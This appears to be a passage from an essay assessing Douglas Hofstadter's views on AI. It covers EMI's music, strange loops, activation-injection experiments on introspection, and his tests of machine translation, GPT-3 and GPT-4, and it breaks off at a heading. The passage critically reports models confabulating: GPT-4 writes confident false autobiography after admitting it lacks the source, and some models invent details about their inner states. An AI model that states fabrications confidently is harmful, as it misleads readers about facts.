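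Hofstadter took EMI on a lecture tour and had his audiences vote on which pieces were genuine. After hearing several short two-voice pieces, about two thirds usually picked out the real Bach, and those who were wrong were not always the less sophisticated listeners. At the Eastman School of Music in Rochester, New York, he played one mazurka by Chopin and one by EMI. Nearly all the composition and music-theory faculty thought EMI's was the Chopin.

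In a test at the University of Oregon, the pianist Winifred Kerner played one piece by Bach, one by EMI and one by her husband, the music theorist Steve Larson. The audience chose EMI's piece as the Bach, according to the Computer History Museum. The press report *Silicon Bach* adds that the audience thought the computer had written Larson's.

These were demonstrations rather than experiments. A single pair of mazurkas can't show how often experts are wrong, because the result depends on which two pieces the lecturer picks. The two-thirds vote on Bach suggests that many listeners could hear some difference. Hutson (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and Musical Creativity*, describes a similar guessing game that Cope used to play with audiences. Most non-musicians were right about half the time and most musicians did only slightly better, but Hutson notes that nobody had run a formal study.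 An earlier assessment, *Computers Compose Music, But Do We Listen?*, praised EMI's pieces for sounding convincing "at first hearing", but an imitation can convince listeners once and become less convincing with repetition. Hofstadter's reaction is better evidence on this point, because he played the mazurka over and over and his surprise grew.

Hofstadter refused to dismiss EMI as trivial, saying that to do so would have been "cowardly and dishonest". His essay in Cope's book *Virtual Music* is titled "Staring Emmy Straight in the Eye—And Doing My Best Not to Flinch", after the program's nickname. In *Sounds Like Bach*, he set out three gloomy conclusions that he might have to draw: that Chopin was much shallower than he had thought, that music in general was, or that the human mind was. The first would mean that Chopin might have been only a fluent craftsman, and that the feelings Hofstadter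 had heard in the music all his life were no guide to the man who wrote it. The last would mean that a few chips could produce the most powerful art without the brain's 100 billion neurons.

Another explanation is that the feeling in EMI's mazurka came from Chopin. The program had never lived, but it built the piece from the work of someone who had. Hofstadter worried that a mechanism thousands or millions of times simpler than a brain could move him. But if the feeling came from Chopin, the mechanism included his mazurkas, which a brain had produced. On this reading, moving music might still depend on someone's experience of life, even if the program that assembles the notes has none.

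EMI therefore refutes part of the forecast. A program without feelings wrote music that moved a devoted and sceptical listener, which Hofstadter had thought a mere forgery could not do. But he had also predicted that composing programs would find no new *kinds* of beauty for a long time, and EMI is little evidence against that, since Cope gave it a composer to imitate each time. A program that developed its own style, which people came to love as they love Chopin's, would be much stronger evidence against him.

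### The strange loop

A strange loop, in Hofstadter's sense, arises when someone moves up or down through the levels of a system and unexpectedly ends up back where they started. His main example is a proof that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had designed a formal system for mathematics, with rules to stop statements from referring to themselves, because such statements can produce paradoxes. Gödel got around the rules by giving every formula a code number. This turned claims about which formulas have proofs into claims about numbers, which the system can express. He then constructed a formula that, once decoded, means that it has no proof in the system. If the system could prove this formula, it would have proved something false. So if the system proves only truths, it can't prove the formula, and the formula is true.

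Hofstadter thinks something similar happens in a brain. It contains patterns of activity that stand for dogs, friends and places, and over the years one of them comes to stand for the person whose brain it is. This pattern influences what the person does, and seeing the results changes the pattern. Hofstadter believes that the "I" is this loop. In *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, Horgan (2025) asked him whether this idea solved the mind-body problem. Hofstadter replied that it explains "quite clearly" what "I" and consciousness are.

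That answer concerns consciousness, but many readers of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* also concluded from the book that intelligence depends on self-reference. The chess forecast, with its talk of jumping out of the system, encourages that reading. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was one of those readers, and now thinks the idea was wrong. In *LLMs and self-referentiality* (2026), he argues that AI systems now outperform most people at most intellectual tasks that are defined well enough to judge, and that nobody had to build self-reference into their network design, chips or training process.

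Aaronson considers two possible exceptions. One is that companies give chatbots instructions about their identity and role, but chatbots can behave intelligently without them. The other is that a language model takes its own earlier words as input when it chooses the next one, which Aaronson regards as ordinary feedback. The models can discuss themselves, and Gödel's theorem, better than most people can. Aaronson thinks they learned this from the same training that taught them about Pokémon and plate tectonics.

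Aaronson compares this with mathematics and computing. The standard axioms of set theory can express theorems about themselves, and a computer can run a program that takes its own code as input. Any sufficiently powerful system has these abilities without anyone adding them on purpose. The most famous uses of self-reference in logic prove that something can't exist, such as a program that decides whether any given program will ever stop. The old idea that turned out to be right, Aaronson argues, was that intelligence is largely a matter of prediction, and prediction a matter of compressing data.

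This is a strong argument against the view that engineers would have to design a strange loop before a machine could hold a conversation, but it is less clear that Hofstadter held that view. Aaronson acknowledges that nothing in the book requires anyone to engineer the loop, and that Hofstadter's defenders could say one emerges in language models by itself. Gödel's proof is an example of this. Russell and Whitehead had tried to keep self-reference out of their system, but the system was powerful enough to express arithmetic, and that made self-reference possible anyway. Aaronson's claim that self-reference arises in any sufficiently powerful system is close to the book's own thesis. The remaining disagreement is over whether self-reference does anything. Aaronson doubts that anyone who hadn't grown up with the book would find loops a useful way to think about language models.

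### Can a model notice its own states?

A model's fluent talk about itself can't show whether it can introspect. Axios' *Anthropic says its Claude models show signs of introspection* (2025) points out that the text models learn from includes plenty of people reflecting on their own thoughts. A model could imitate them without having any access to what is going on inside it. To check a model's report, researchers therefore need independent knowledge of what is happening inside it.

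In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, did this by putting the "thought" into the model. For the idea of capital letters, for instance, the experimenters recorded the model's internal activity on a text written in capitals and subtracted its activity on a control text. They then added the difference to the model's activity in an unrelated conversation. They had told the model that such injections were possible, and they asked whether it noticed one. In other trials they injected nothing, to see whether it would report a thought that wasn't there.

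The model sometimes reported an injection and correctly named the concept before the injected pattern had affected its output in a way that revealed the concept. Since it couldn't have inferred the answer by reading its own output, it must have detected something internally.

Anthropic's best models at the time, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in only about 20 percent of trials under the best conditions. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists hacked Claude's brain and it noticed* adds that the models frequently made up details about the experience, and quotes Lindsey calling the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent". Lindsey also found that models could strengthen their internal activity for a concept when asked to think about it. This is closer to a loop than reporting a state is, because the model also changes the state.

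Later experiments showed that a model's reports about its internal states depend heavily on how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with Qwen-32B, an open model. By default it denied noticing anything, and its measured sensitivity to injections was 0.3 percent. When the researchers first gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, this rose to 39.9 percent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. A model that had merely become more willing to say yes would have given many more false alarms. The researchers also found signs of detection that were clear in the network's middle layers and faded in the last ones, so the network registered the injection but didn't report it.

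These models can detect that something happened more easily than they can identify what it was. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used nine concepts and measured how much the model's answer revealed about which one they had injected. The document raised this from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, but a model that always named the right concept would score about 3.2 bits. When other researchers repeated Lindsey's experiment on large open models, the models often detected something odd but could not identify it. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

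The wording of the tests is also a reason for some caution. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) prints the prompt, in which a researcher claims to be able to inject "thoughts" into the model's "mind" and asks whether it detects one. A second language model then judges whether the reply claims to have noticed anything. Trials without an injection guard against a model that simply goes along with the prompt, but they don't show that "thought" is the right word for what a model detects. In IBM's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts*, David Cox of IBM Research wasn't surprised that a model would monitor its internal processes to some extent if that helped with its training task, and doubted that anyone should philosophize too hard about it yet.

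Alexis Hunt, the first commenter on Aaronson's post, suggested that people may also invent accounts of their own minds. Hunt mentions aphantasia, the inability to form mental images, which Western culture took a very long time to name, partly because each person knew only their own inner life. Unreliable reports about one's own mind therefore don't rule out a self.

The experiments somewhat support the idea that self-monitoring can emerge without anyone designing it. They offer less support for the idea that intelligence depends on it, since the models that could hold excellent conversations usually failed to detect tampering with them. But the tampering is artificial, and a model might track its ordinary activity better. A more direct test would be to find the part of a network that represents the model itself and disable it. If the model then reasoned worse about chess or plumbing, and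 not only about itself, that would be good evidence for Hofstadter's view.

### Moving the goalposts

AI researchers have long complained that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds. In 1996, Drew McDermott told his introductory AI class that computers would need many years to challenge the best chess players. After the rematch, McDermott (1997) admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* and observed that many people were now "rushing to assure us" that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent. Time's *How Hard Is Chess*, for example, granted that no human could beat the champion without significant intelligence, but declared that Deep Blue had no more of a mind than a flowerpot.

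People should sometimes change their criteria, though. If someone believes that only a general intelligence could win at chess, and a program that can do nothing else wins, they have learned that chess doesn't require general intelligence. Changing the test is legitimate if they can say what they learned, admit what they got wrong and say what would count against them next time, but it is an evasion if their only objection to the old test is that a machine passed it.

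By this standard, Hofstadter did fairly well on chess. He admitted his error more than a year before Kasparov lost the rematch, and he gave a reason that anybody could check. But he changed his view of chess without changing his view of intelligence. The comparison with flight also weakens his position, because an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. By the same reasoning, a machine that plays chess well without human-style thought might still be thinking.

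In the same 1996 interview he said that music and literature, unlike chess, require a soul. EMI's mazurka had shaken him the year before, so he knew this claim might not hold. He did say that it would fail if a computer created music or literature at an artistic level, which he would consider "a terrible thing". His first two gloomy conclusions about EMI, that Chopin or music might be shallow, repeat what he had said about chess. Someone who always responds this way can never be proved wrong, because they will call anything a machine manages to do shallow. His third conclusion, that the human mind might be shallower than he thought, avoids this problem because it would count against his own theory of the mind.

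Davis was less careful, writing that the 1996 match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" because Kasparov had won by stepping back and finding the machine's weaknesses. But Davis added that the essential point would stand even if a later program overcame those weaknesses. Kasparov's win can't be evidence for the importance of abstraction if his loss a year later would not have been evidence against it. Davis had a stronger argument in the questions about bishops and checkmate, which Deep Blue couldn't answer whether it won or lost.

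AI enthusiasts also change their criteria for machine thinking. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and helped to design a program that imitated a grandmaster's thinking. He told the New York Times in 1996 that he had not foreseen that computer chess would rely mostly on brute force. He still called what Deep Blue did thinking, because it recognized useless moves and discarded them. The philosopher John Searle, who called the machine "a hunk of junk" in the same article, still required consciousness, so no chess result could have changed his view.

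The claim that a strange loop has emerged in language models is harder to classify. Hofstadter's central example in 1979 was already a loop that nobody intended, so the claim isn't an excuse invented after the models succeeded. But if its defenders find a loop in every capable machine, no evidence could count against it. They could make it testable by predicting what a model would lose if researchers disabled its representation of itself.

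## What did his tests of Google Translate and GPT show?

Hofstadter tested language systems himself and reported on Google Translate in *The Atlantic* in January 2018, on the language model GPT-3 in *The Economist* in June 2022, and on its successor GPT-4 in *The Atlantic* in July 2023. Each time he argued that the system produced fluent text without understanding it. He picked examples that would expose their weaknesses, so his tests can't show how often the systems failed. But they do show what kind of mistake the systems made, and whether someone who understood the text could have made it.

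### His car and her car

For his French test, Hofstadter wrote a remark about a couple whose house contains two of everything. *Douglas Hofstadter on the limitations of machine translation* reproduces the remark, which mentions "his car and her car", goes on to their towels in the same way, and ends with his library and hers. Google Translate turned the first two pairs into "sa voiture et sa voiture, ses serviettes et ses serviettes". The French loses the distinction between his things and hers, because "sa" and "ses" can each mean either "his" or "her".

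English uses "his" or "her" depending on the owner, while French possessives agree with the thing owned. *Voiture* is feminine, so a car is *sa voiture* whether it belongs to a man or a woman, and *serviettes* is plural, so his towels and her towels are both *ses serviettes*. A program can therefore replace every possessive with a correct French form and still lose the contrast between husband and wife, which is the point of the sentence. A French speaker can restore it by adding *à lui* (his) or *à elle* (hers). To see that these words are needed, a translator has to notice that the sentence is about a couple with matching possessions, even though no single word in it refers to a couple.

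The program also made a plain error at the end, using the plural *les siennes* for the wife's one library. Hofstadter thought the final "s" of "hers" had caused the mistake.

The German passage, by a mathematician, described right-wing professors in Austria after the First World War. They wanted to protect their institutions from people whom the author called *die Ungeraden*, a word that normally describes odd numbers. Google Translate wrote "the odd", and Hofstadter preferred "the Undesirables". Another clause meant that female scholars were out of the question anyway, but the program's translation did not show that the scholars were women.

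Readers with good German discussed Hofstadter's translation in the comments on Language Log's *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018), a post by the Sinologist Victor Mair. One agreed with Hofstadter about the women. But two would have kept the author's joke about odd numbers, which Google's "the odd" hints at and Hofstadter's "the Undesirables" erases. One also pointed out that Hofstadter had mistranslated a word meaning "the most defenceless" as "the most likely to be dismissed". Another commenter, a doctoral student in language processing, complained that Hofstadter's explanations of the program's errors could only be guesswork, and added that Google's engineers had designed the system to represent the meaning of whole sentences, not to swap words one at a time. If so, the French result is more telling, because the program processed the whole remark and its translation still didn't show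 that the remark was about a couple.

### South study walking

The Chinese passage came from a memoir by the playwright Yang Jiang. Her husband, Qian Zhongshu, has just joined a committee translating the works of Chairman Mao, and an old friend comes to congratulate him. The original says that Qian still supervises graduate students, which Google translated as "He is still a graduate student." The second character of "Zhongshu" means "book", and where Qian speaks anxiously to his wife, Google's version has "the book of fear in the book" speaking to her.

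Qian tells her that the friend thought he was going to become something written with five Chinese characters, which individually mean south, book, room, go and walk. Google Translate produced "South study walking". In *South Study Walking*, an excerpt from the *Atlantic* essay, Hofstadter admits that the phrase was "utterly opaque" to him too. But he knew that strolling in a study made no sense there, so he searched for the phrase on Google and worked through some Chinese web pages. He learned that it was a Qing dynasty (1644–1911) title for a scholar who helped the emperor compose official statements in the palace's south study. He translated it as "South Study special aide".

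When he fed one of those web pages to Google Translate, it returned a paragraph that he called "a random word salad". He spent hours translating the same paragraph himself.

This is the best of the 2018 examples because Hofstadter and the program lacked the same knowledge at the start. He noticed that his first reading was absurd and looked for a better one, much as Copycat drops a reading of xyz that doesn't work. He pointed out that Google Translate could not search the web, but it also gave no sign that anything was wrong.

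### Usefulness and method

Mair translated the Chinese passage before looking at Hofstadter's version. The two translations agree closely until the last paragraph, where Mair attributed the difference to being a Sinologist, which Hofstadter is not. Mair immediately suspected that the "southern study" was a term from the imperial bureaucracy, and wrote "the emperor's literary aide". Mair also recognized Qian's closing words as a set phrase meaning that one should not seek merit but only try to avoid mistakes. Google's translation ended with "not for meritorious service, but for nothing".

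Mair accepted that the program made these errors but thought the comparison unfair, since nobody "in their right mind" would expect a machine to match a skilled and creative human translator. In his view, people use machine translation to get the gist of a text in a language they can't read. A month later, Language Log's *The elegance of Google Translate* (2018) praised the program for a concise English version of a German sentence. But a commenter on Mair's post who used the program in Taiwan to translate a restaurant review of about 50 characters couldn't tell from the result whether the reviewer recommended the place.

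Hofstadter was asking whether the program understood anything, so defending its usefulness doesn't really answer him. The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit addressed that question directly in *Doug Hofstadter, Flight, and AI* (2018). Hofstadter had complained that the program was not reading, only "processing text". Shallit replied that people process text too, and that what matters is whether the translation is any good. He compared the complaint to saying that an aeroplane can't fly because it doesn't flap its wings, a comparison Hofstadter had used in 1996 to explain how a machine could play chess without thinking.

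Shallit also rejected Hofstadter's claim that machines will need emotions and experiences to translate novels and jokes well. Shallit can translate a passage about war without having been in a war. He saw no good reason to think that excellent translations require experience of life if programs can already produce mediocre ones without it.

That last step is weak, because a method can work up to a point and then stop improving. The war example is better, though even a translator who has never seen a battle has felt fear. An anonymous commenter defended Hofstadter, saying that Hofstadter wanted to know how intelligent the translator was and that his definition of intelligence included having fluid concepts. Shallit called this too vague to use without testable criteria. His demand is fair, and Hofstadter's next test came closer to meeting it.

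### The Golden Gate Bridge in Egypt

In *Large Language models and the reverse turing test*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski (2022) reprints Hofstadter's essay on GPT-3 from *The Economist*. The essay begins with a list of things Hofstadter had never expected or wished to see machines do in his lifetime. One was to "translate complex, highly idiomatic passages in a split second". Four and a half years earlier, he had mocked Google Translate's word salad. His strongest claim was about jokes, novels and poems, so this didn't refute him, but it shows how quickly his examples from 2018 went out of date.

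He then described questions that he and a colleague, David Bender, had put to GPT-3. They asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported for the second time across Egypt, and GPT-3 gave the answer October 2016. For when Egypt was transported across the bridge, it gave October 13, 2017. It also answered that fried eggs typically have toast and fruit for breakfast, and that a violin breaks into four parts if someone drops a jelly bean on it. They asked why the number of President Obama's friends isn't prime, and GPT-3 answered that Obama "is not a prime number".

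Hofstadter called these answers "cluelessly clueless", meaning that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea what it was saying. He concluded that it had no concepts, only a vast amount of absorbed text. When that text contained nothing about a subject, such as dropping a grain of salt on the Andromeda galaxy, he said, it babbled. He thought most users never saw this because they asked easy questions that published text already answered.

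This test is cleverer than the translations. Anyone who knows what bridges and countries are can tell that nobody has carried either across the other, even if they have never read about it. Memorized text shouldn't help much, so a good answer would be some evidence that a system has concepts. A bad answer is harder to interpret, because a system might have the concepts and fail to use them.

One of the nine questions was also a poor choice. Hofstadter and Bender asked for the world record for walking across the English Channel, and GPT-3's answer was 18 hours and 33 minutes. That figure was made up, but the question isn't clearly nonsense, because a Sudanese refugee, Abdul Rahman Haroun, walked nearly the whole length of the Channel Tunnel in 2015.

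### "Yo be real"

GPT-3 continued whatever text a user gave it and was not trained to be a helpful chatbot. After a list of questions with short factual answers, the most likely continuation was another short factual answer. Users had run into this before Hofstadter did. In an example from *Teaching GPT-3 to Identify Nonsense*, someone asked GPT-3 which colorless green ideas sleep furiously and got an earnest, garbled reply. Nick Cammarata of OpenAI explained that the model was "not trying to be right" but trying to complete what it thought the AI in the text would do. Cammarata added an introduction saying that the AI was brilliant, answered normal questions, and replied "yo be real" to nonsense. With two examples of nonsense added as well, GPT-3 began to object to nonsense questions.

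Soon after the *Economist* essay appeared, an online forum user tried a similar instruction and reported that GPT-3 could often tell meaningful questions from nonsensical ones.

Sejnowski ran a comparable experiment. When his introduction only described a highly intelligent question-answering bot, GPT-3 dated the bridge's second trip across Egypt to 1978 and gave the Channel record as 10 hours and 33 minutes. Hofstadter got different answers, as one would expect if the model makes up such details each time. Sejnowski then added one sentence saying that the bot would reply "Nonsense" to nonsense questions. With that addition, GPT-3 rejected both questions and still correctly named Barcelona as the host of the 1992 Olympics.

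In a further version, Sejnowski asked GPT-3 for reasons. It refused to say how many angels fit on a pin because angels are not physical and don't occupy space. It also rejected "How tall is an ant?" because ants come in many sizes. Sejnowski thought such replies would count as reasoned if a person gave them. The reply about ants is at best pedantic, since most people would say a few millimetres. But the bot had been instructed to reject questions with "no clear answer" as well as nonsense, which partly explains that reply.

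These experiments refute the simplest reading of Hofstadter's verdict, that the model could not distinguish sense from nonsense at all. If that were true, adding one sentence to the prompt could not have made it sort questions correctly. The network already contained the information needed to do this, but Hofstadter's prompts had not elicited it.

Hofstadter's defenders can reply that the added sentence gives away most of the answer. People rarely ask nonsense questions, so without a warning it takes strong evidence to conclude that a question is nonsense. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is nonsense, and that a program detects only that "Obama" and "prime number" seldom appear together. If such a mismatch is a hundred times as common in nonsense questions as in sensible ones, the chance that this question is nonsense rises only to about 1 percent. But if a warning has already raised the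 program's starting estimate to one in three, the same clue raises the chance to about 98 percent. A program that has been warned can therefore rely on a crude statistical cue, while someone who knows what a prime number is has much better evidence and doesn't need the warning.

Ernest Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, and would therefore reject a question that was odd but meaningful. To test this, Davis revised the instruction so that GPT-3 could answer the question, reply "I don't know" if the question made sense but it couldn't answer it, or reply "yo be real" if the question was nonsense. Davis also gave it an example of each kind of reply.

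GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when Davis asked whether the number of muses is the same as the number of planets in the solar system. (There are nine muses and eight planets.) It gave the same reply when asked whether there are any Dutch landscape paintings within a mile of a hot dog stand. It answered that it didn't know whether someone can put a tomato on top of a driver's license, whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, or whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address in the *Iliad*. But it correctly answered that it didn't know the name of the prophet Amos's mother, and correctly replied "yo be real" when asked for the name of Amos's pet lobster.

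When GPT-3 gave a definite answer, it was right five times and wrong twice. Davis judged that, on this very small sample, it told the categories apart better than chance but was "certainly not reliable". That fits the idea that GPT-3 could roughly detect how strange a question was better than it fits the idea that GPT-3 could picture a tomato on a driver's license and see that this is possible.

### The mirror hypothesis

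Sejnowski drew a larger conclusion from the effect of the instructions by comparing Hofstadter's essay with two conversations that Google employees had with LaMDA, one of the company's language models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas told it a story about three children in a playground, in which a girl gives a boy a dandelion and he crushes it. LaMDA explained how the girl might feel and why the third child might be pleased. Blake Lemoine asked LaMDA whether it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and it said that it would. Agüera y Arcas saw social understanding in LaMDA and Lemoine saw a person, while Hofstadter saw no sign of a mind in GPT.

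Sejnowski thinks Hofstadter got silly answers because he asked silly questions. In his view, a language model can take on almost any character, and it reflects the beliefs and intelligence of whoever is talking to it. He called this a reverse Turing test because the conversation reveals more about the person than about the machine. He suggests that if a person had given the same answers, we might assume they were playing along with the joke.

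He also proposed testing the idea by having human raters score the intelligence of both the interviewer and the model in each conversation. If the idea is right, the two scores should be highly correlated. He didn't run the study but invited readers to score the three interviews informally.

Such a correlation would not prove much by itself, because people also give duller answers to dull questions. The experimenters would need to have the same interviewers talk to people and check whether the models reflected the interviewers more strongly than the people did. Hofstadter's test also doesn't fit the idea that smarter people make the model look smarter, because GPT-3's answers reflected the absurdity of his questions, not his intelligence. The model seems to mirror the kind of conversation more than the interviewer's mind.

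The hypothesis is a good warning against judging a model from one transcript, whether impressive or foolish. Sejnowski's careful instructions may have made GPT-3 look wise, just as Hofstadter's questions may have made it look stupid. But part of Hofstadter's complaint still holds. A person who plays along with a joke knows it's a joke and can stop at any time, whereas GPT-3 stopped when someone wrote into the text that it would.

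### Made-up Swedish

Two months after the GPT-3 essay, Hofstadter combined his two earlier ideas in a new test of machine translation. In *Wacky Jabber*, published in Inference, he explains that he had been reading a lot of Swedish and began to invent Swedish-sounding words. He wrote a paragraph of them, joined by real Swedish words such as those for "and", "the" and "not", like Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". He gave it to Google Translate and DeepL, and a friend gave it to the Chinese system Baidu.

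Hofstadter would have translated one phrase as "with the inlooped tramplezes, it blubbed untwickly". Google's version was "with the slivers of wood thrown in, it remained undisturbed". DeepL had drums in place of the wood, and Baidu had "stuffed wooden bundles". The programs apparently treated his invented words as misspellings and replaced them with the nearest real words. None of them indicated that the text wasn't Swedish. Hofstadter took the disagreement between the three versions as proof that none of the programs understood anything.

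In one place, though, all the programs' translations described something as excellently free of whining. Hofstadter believed he had made up every noun and adjective, but *ypperlig* is an ordinary Swedish word for "excellent" and *gnål* means nagging or whining, so the programs were translating real words there.

A translation program also has to turn any input into English and has no way to decline, so it was in the same position as GPT-3 before anyone told GPT-3 that it could object. Still, a human translator in that position would probably have asked what was going on.

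### An essay in Hofstadter's name

The third of the magazine tests was unplanned. Sami Al-Suwailem, an admirer of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, wanted to post the story of how the book came about but didn't want to trouble Hofstadter. He asked GPT-4 to write a one-page essay called "Why Did I Write GEB?", based on the twentieth-anniversary edition, and sent the result to Hofstadter for approval. *Gödel, Escher, Bach, and AI* (Hofstadter, 2023) includes the essay and Hofstadter's reply, in which he calls it "a travesty from top to bottom".

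Much of his complaint is about style. GPT-4's essay used phrases such as "intricate tapestry of ideas" and "the broader human quest for understanding and meaning", which he found so vague that they were almost meaningless. He prefers concrete stories, and calls his own way of writing "horsies-and-doggies style". The essay contained no humour and never mentioned the vivid analogies found throughout the book. It barely alluded to the dialogues between Achilles and the Tortoise, which he thinks are the main reason people liked the book.

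It was also wrong about the facts. In GPT-4's account, the young Hofstadter studied the works of Gödel, Escher and Bach, noticed a common thread, and built the book on it. In reality, he came across a short book about Gödel's proof when he was 14 and felt that it had something to do with the mystery of the self. In 1972, during a car trip from Oregon to New York, he set out his ideas in a 32-page letter to a friend. He wrote the first manuscript by hand in about a month in 1973. It was called *Gödel's Theorem and the Human Brain*, had no pictures, and didn't mention Bach.

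Hofstadter brought in Bach the following spring, when he titled one of his dialogues "Fugue" on a whim and then realized that he could write others that really had the form of a fugue or a canon. He brought in Escher a few months later, after his father read the typescript and said it needed pictures. GPT-4 also wrote that Hofstadter had a passion for "uncovering hidden connections". He replied that he had never had such a passion. His motive was to explain what an "I" is.

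GPT-4 had inferred the book's origin from its title, a reasonable guess that most people who had heard of the book but never read the preface would probably make too. This failure differs from the one on the question about carrying a bridge across Egypt. Here the question made sense, Hofstadter had already published the true answer, and the false answer was plausible enough that a reader who didn't know him would have had no reason to doubt it.

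GPT-4's text began with an apology for being unable to access specific books and a statement that it would rely on general knowledge. Hofstadter reprinted this apology without discussing it, but it bears on his earlier verdict that GPT-3 had no idea that it had no idea. GPT-4 output an accurate statement of its own ignorance and then a page of confident autobiography anyway. A human ghostwriter who had not read the preface would have asked for a copy, or at least kept to what the book contains.

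The episode is weak evidence about GPT-4 in general, because it involves one request and one reply, and Al-Suwailem had asked for an essay, not a list of what the model could verify. Hofstadter's larger worry was that people would come to accept such systems as reliable authorities on the world, which would undermine "the very nature of truth" on which society depends. That danger grows as the false answers become more plausible, so GPT-4's guess about the book illustrates it better than GPT-3's answer about fried eggs.

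### Asking again

A contributor to *Douglas Hofstadter concerned about AI xrisk* tried some of the original nonsense questions on GPT-4 and found that it answered them correctly. By then *The Economist* had published the questions with an explanation of why they were absurd, and other people had discussed them online, so later models may have learned about them from that text. A fair repeat would need new nonsense questions, mixed without warning with odd but sensible ones like Davis's about the hot dog stand. Otherwise, a model could do well by rejecting every unfamiliar question.

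New nonsense questions would not detect the failure in GPT-4's essay, though, where the question was sensible but the model lacked the facts. To measure that failure, testers need to ask ordinary factual questions, including some too obscure for the model to answer reliably, and accept "I don't know" as an answer. They also need to count correct answers, not only wrong ones, because a model that declined every question would never state a falsehood but would be too cautious, as GPT-3 was about the tomato.

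## Has Hofstadter changed his mind?

In July 2023, *The Atlantic* published Hofstadter's attack on an essay by GPT-4. In a podcast released little more than a week earlier, he had said that his most basic beliefs about AI were collapsing. For years he had expressed scorn for AI mostly in print and fear of it mostly in private.

### The meeting at Google

In May 2014 Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who later told LaMDA the story about the dandelion, arranged for Hofstadter to speak to about 20 of Google's AI engineers. Mitchell also attended, and describes the meeting in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. Several of the engineers said that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* had drawn them into the field. Hofstadter told them, "I am terrified. Terrified." Most of Mitchell's other quotations from him come from a later interview, which she says matches the content and tone of his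 talk.

Hofstadter told the engineers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess and that EMI's music had threatened what he most cherished about humanity. He also worried about Google's enthusiasm for Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who predicts a singularity, in which AI will improve itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. Hofstadter strongly doubted this, but he thought Kurzweil might be wrong only about the dates, in which case he said humans would be "relics."

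The engineers seemed mystified, and several predicted human-level AI within about 30 years. Mitchell, who didn't expect it within a century, was also confused. She came to believe that Hofstadter mainly feared that intelligence and creativity would prove too easy to produce, and that a "bag of tricks" could do what Chopin did. She thought malicious or very clever machines worried him less.

His essays of 2018 and 2022 gave readers little sense of this fear. They don't strictly contradict it, since someone can find today's program empty and still fear its successors. But his confidence rested on an assumption he had stated in an essay after Deep Blue's victory. He wrote that he did not expect full human intelligence to come from something "far simpler, architecturally speaking, than a human brain". If that assumption is right, a program with a simple design can't be close to a human mind,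 however good its output looks. By 2023 he was no longer sure that it was right.

### "Some part of me says five years"

Hofstadter told Kim in the June 2023 podcast that certain systems had begun to give him pause about 20 years earlier. He said AI had then reached one supposedly unreachable goal after another: chess, Go, translation, sensible answers to difficult questions, even poetry. He called it traumatic "when some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He felt that machines would soon eclipse the human race and become as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He thought about this every day, and it depressed him.

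When he said "soon", part of him meant five years, part meant 20, and part had no idea. Counting from the interview, those guesses give 2028 and 2043, whereas he had once expected machines to need hundreds of years. He offered no calculation and said he had no way of knowing, so his guesses are better evidence of his lost confidence than of when anything will happen.

He didn't claim that machines had already overtaken people. He had recently seen ChatGPT "prove" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, though *n* = 1 gives 4. But such nonsense was becoming rarer. His old standard was that symbols have meaning when they track the world, and by that standard he felt he had to grant ChatGPT's words some meaning, and with it some ideas, thought and consciousness. He called this a slippery slope and said nobody knew how far down the slope the systems were.

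He even wavered about whether machines could have selves. He had no sense of anyone behind the pharmacy's phone line, but with GPT-4 he felt there was something more that "merits the word I". He worried that machines were already becoming at least partial selves.

### A network that runs in one direction

Hofstadter had been "completely surprised" that language models are feed-forward, which means that signals travel from the first layer of the network to the last and never back. In a brain, many connections run from later stages of processing to earlier ones, so activity can circulate. He would never have expected deep thinking to come from neurons firing in only one direction. He said that it still made no sense to him, but that perhaps this only showed he was naive.

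Hofstadter's own theories depend on feedback. Copycat revises its first description of xyz when the rule fails, and in his account of the self, the "I" forms as a brain perceives the results of its own actions. A single pass through a language model has no such feedback, so if a late layer contains evidence that an early layer processed the question incorrectly, the network can't send that evidence back to the early layer.

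The usual reply is that a single pass produces only one word, or part of one. The program adds that word to the text and runs the whole network again on the longer text, so the complete system contains a loop. Suppose a model has to multiply 47 by 36. If it must answer immediately, it has to do all the arithmetic in a fixed number of layers. If it first writes that 47 times 30 is 1,410 and 47 times 6 is 282, later passes can use those results and only need to add them to get 1,692. The model can therefore take more steps by writing more words, even though the number of steps per word is fixed.

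The loop is narrow because one word carries far less information than the activity that produced it. The network keeps some of that activity, and each layer can use what the layer below it computed for earlier words, but this information moves only upwards. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written word. Reasoning models, which came out after this interview, use this route much more by writing out long sequences of trial and error.

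Hofstadter was therefore right about a single step but wrong about a whole answer. His surprise is still partly justified, because a model can often find the right word for a situation before it has written anything to reread. Rereading its own output does create a loop, but that alone doesn't make it a *strange* loop. A thermostat also responds to the results of its own actions and has no picture of itself, and Aaronson considers a model's rereading the same kind of ordinary feedback.

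Hofstadter told Kim that language models also made him suspect that the human mind was less mysterious and complex than he had believed when he wrote his books. He had considered the same gloomy conclusion after hearing EMI. But that conclusion doesn't follow from the simplicity of a language model's design. The method for building a language model is simple, but the trained network has many billions of weights shaped by a vast amount of human writing. Evolution is also a simple process, and it produced the brain.

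### Two statements on one day

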